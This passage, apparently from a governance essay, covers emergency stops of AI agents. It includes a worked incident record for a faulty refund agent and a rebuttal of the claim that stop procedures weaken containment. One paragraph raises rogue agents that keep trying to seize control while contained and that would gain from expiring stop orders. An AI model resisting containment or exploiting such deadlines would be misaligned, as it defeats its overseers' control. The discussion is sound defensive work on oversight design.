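People who stop a system in good faith should face no penalty if they are wrong. As the refund example showed, a manager can be wrong two times in three and still be deciding sensibly. If the shop counts those stops against her, she will wait for more certainty next time, and each minute of waiting will cost £2,000. This protection should not cover deliberate misuse. The English train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19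 minutes each. The reviewer should therefore ask whether the person had an honest reason for the stop, and should count it as deliberate misuse if a platform invents a security problem to justify one.

Operators also need a reason to cooperate. Eide and Holt warn that permanent suspension would encourage operators to avoid detection. A company that knows its suspension can be lifted has less to lose by reporting its own fault.

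### A complete record for the refund agent

Suppose the agent starts approving bad refunds at 10:02 on a Tuesday. The finished record might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | 10:08:00. Refunds reached £12,000 within an hour. |
| Stopped by | Circuit breaker, at 10:08:30 |
| Reason code | LIMIT |
| Scope | All refunds by this agent. It can still answer questions. |
| What keeps it stopped | The shop has revoked its payment credential. Only the finance controller may approve a new one. |
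| Copies and sub-agents | None running |
| Evidence | Log of 260 refunds worth £13,000. A clerk checked 20, and all broke the returns policy. |
| Work under way | 120 refunds worth £6,000 were at the bank. The bank cancelled 90 and paid 30. |
| Authority expires | 10:38 |
| Renewal | 10:31, by the duty manager, until 14:31. New reason: the clerk's check of 20 refunds. Cause not yet known. |
| Cause | Found at 11:20. A policy update had left out the 30-day limit on returns. |
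| Restart conditions | The agent refuses all 290 bad refunds in a replay, then proposes 100 new ones without error. |
| Restart | 11:40, shadow mode. 12:40, finance controller approves. 12:45, live at five refunds a minute. 16:45, full service. |
| Reviewer | Finance controller, who neither runs nor repairs the agent |
| Findings | Wednesday. Stop justified. Loss of £14,500 before any recovery. A lower limit would trip on ordinary busy days, so it stays at £12,000. |
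| Change | Every policy update must pass the replay test before it goes live. |
| Closed | The following Monday, after the test caught a deliberately faulty update |

Customers went without refunds from 10:08 until shadow mode began at 11:40, which cost the shop about £5,500. If the duty manager had missed the 10:38 deadline, refunds would have stayed off and the head of operations would have received the alarm.

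### Does the procedure weaken the stop?

The main objection to these requirements is that they hinder containment. At £2,000 a minute in losses, a three-minute form costs £6,000. Expiry dates look even worse, because a dangerous system could resume while the right manager is asleep. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers cases in which containment temporarily restrains rogue agents but doesn't end their efforts to take control. Such agents would benefit from any deadline that forced people to release them.

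Staff should stop the system before writing anything down. When a circuit breaker stops it, the breaker records the time, reason code and log automatically. A clerk who stops it with a button should have to choose at most one code, with UNKNOWN as the default, and can add the evidence during the next half-hour.

Expiry is dangerous only if it restarts the system. Under the shop's rules, a missed deadline leaves refunds off and alerts somebody more senior. A long emergency also doesn't have to require many renewals. The ten days that OpenAI needed to shut down its models would have taken 479 renewals with a half-hour limit, but only three under the shop's table.

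The objection is stronger when an outside authority has stopped a company's system, because that order does lapse. A certifier that is too slow, or too close to the company, could then let a faulty agent return. The authority should therefore send its evidence to the certifier on the first day, so that the certifier can decide on the certificate before the order expires.

Someone must also be on duty who has the authority to renew and knows enough to decide whether to do so. For a small shop, that could mean paying a manager to be on call every night. If that costs more than the agent earns after closing time, the shop should stop the agent from issuing refunds at night.
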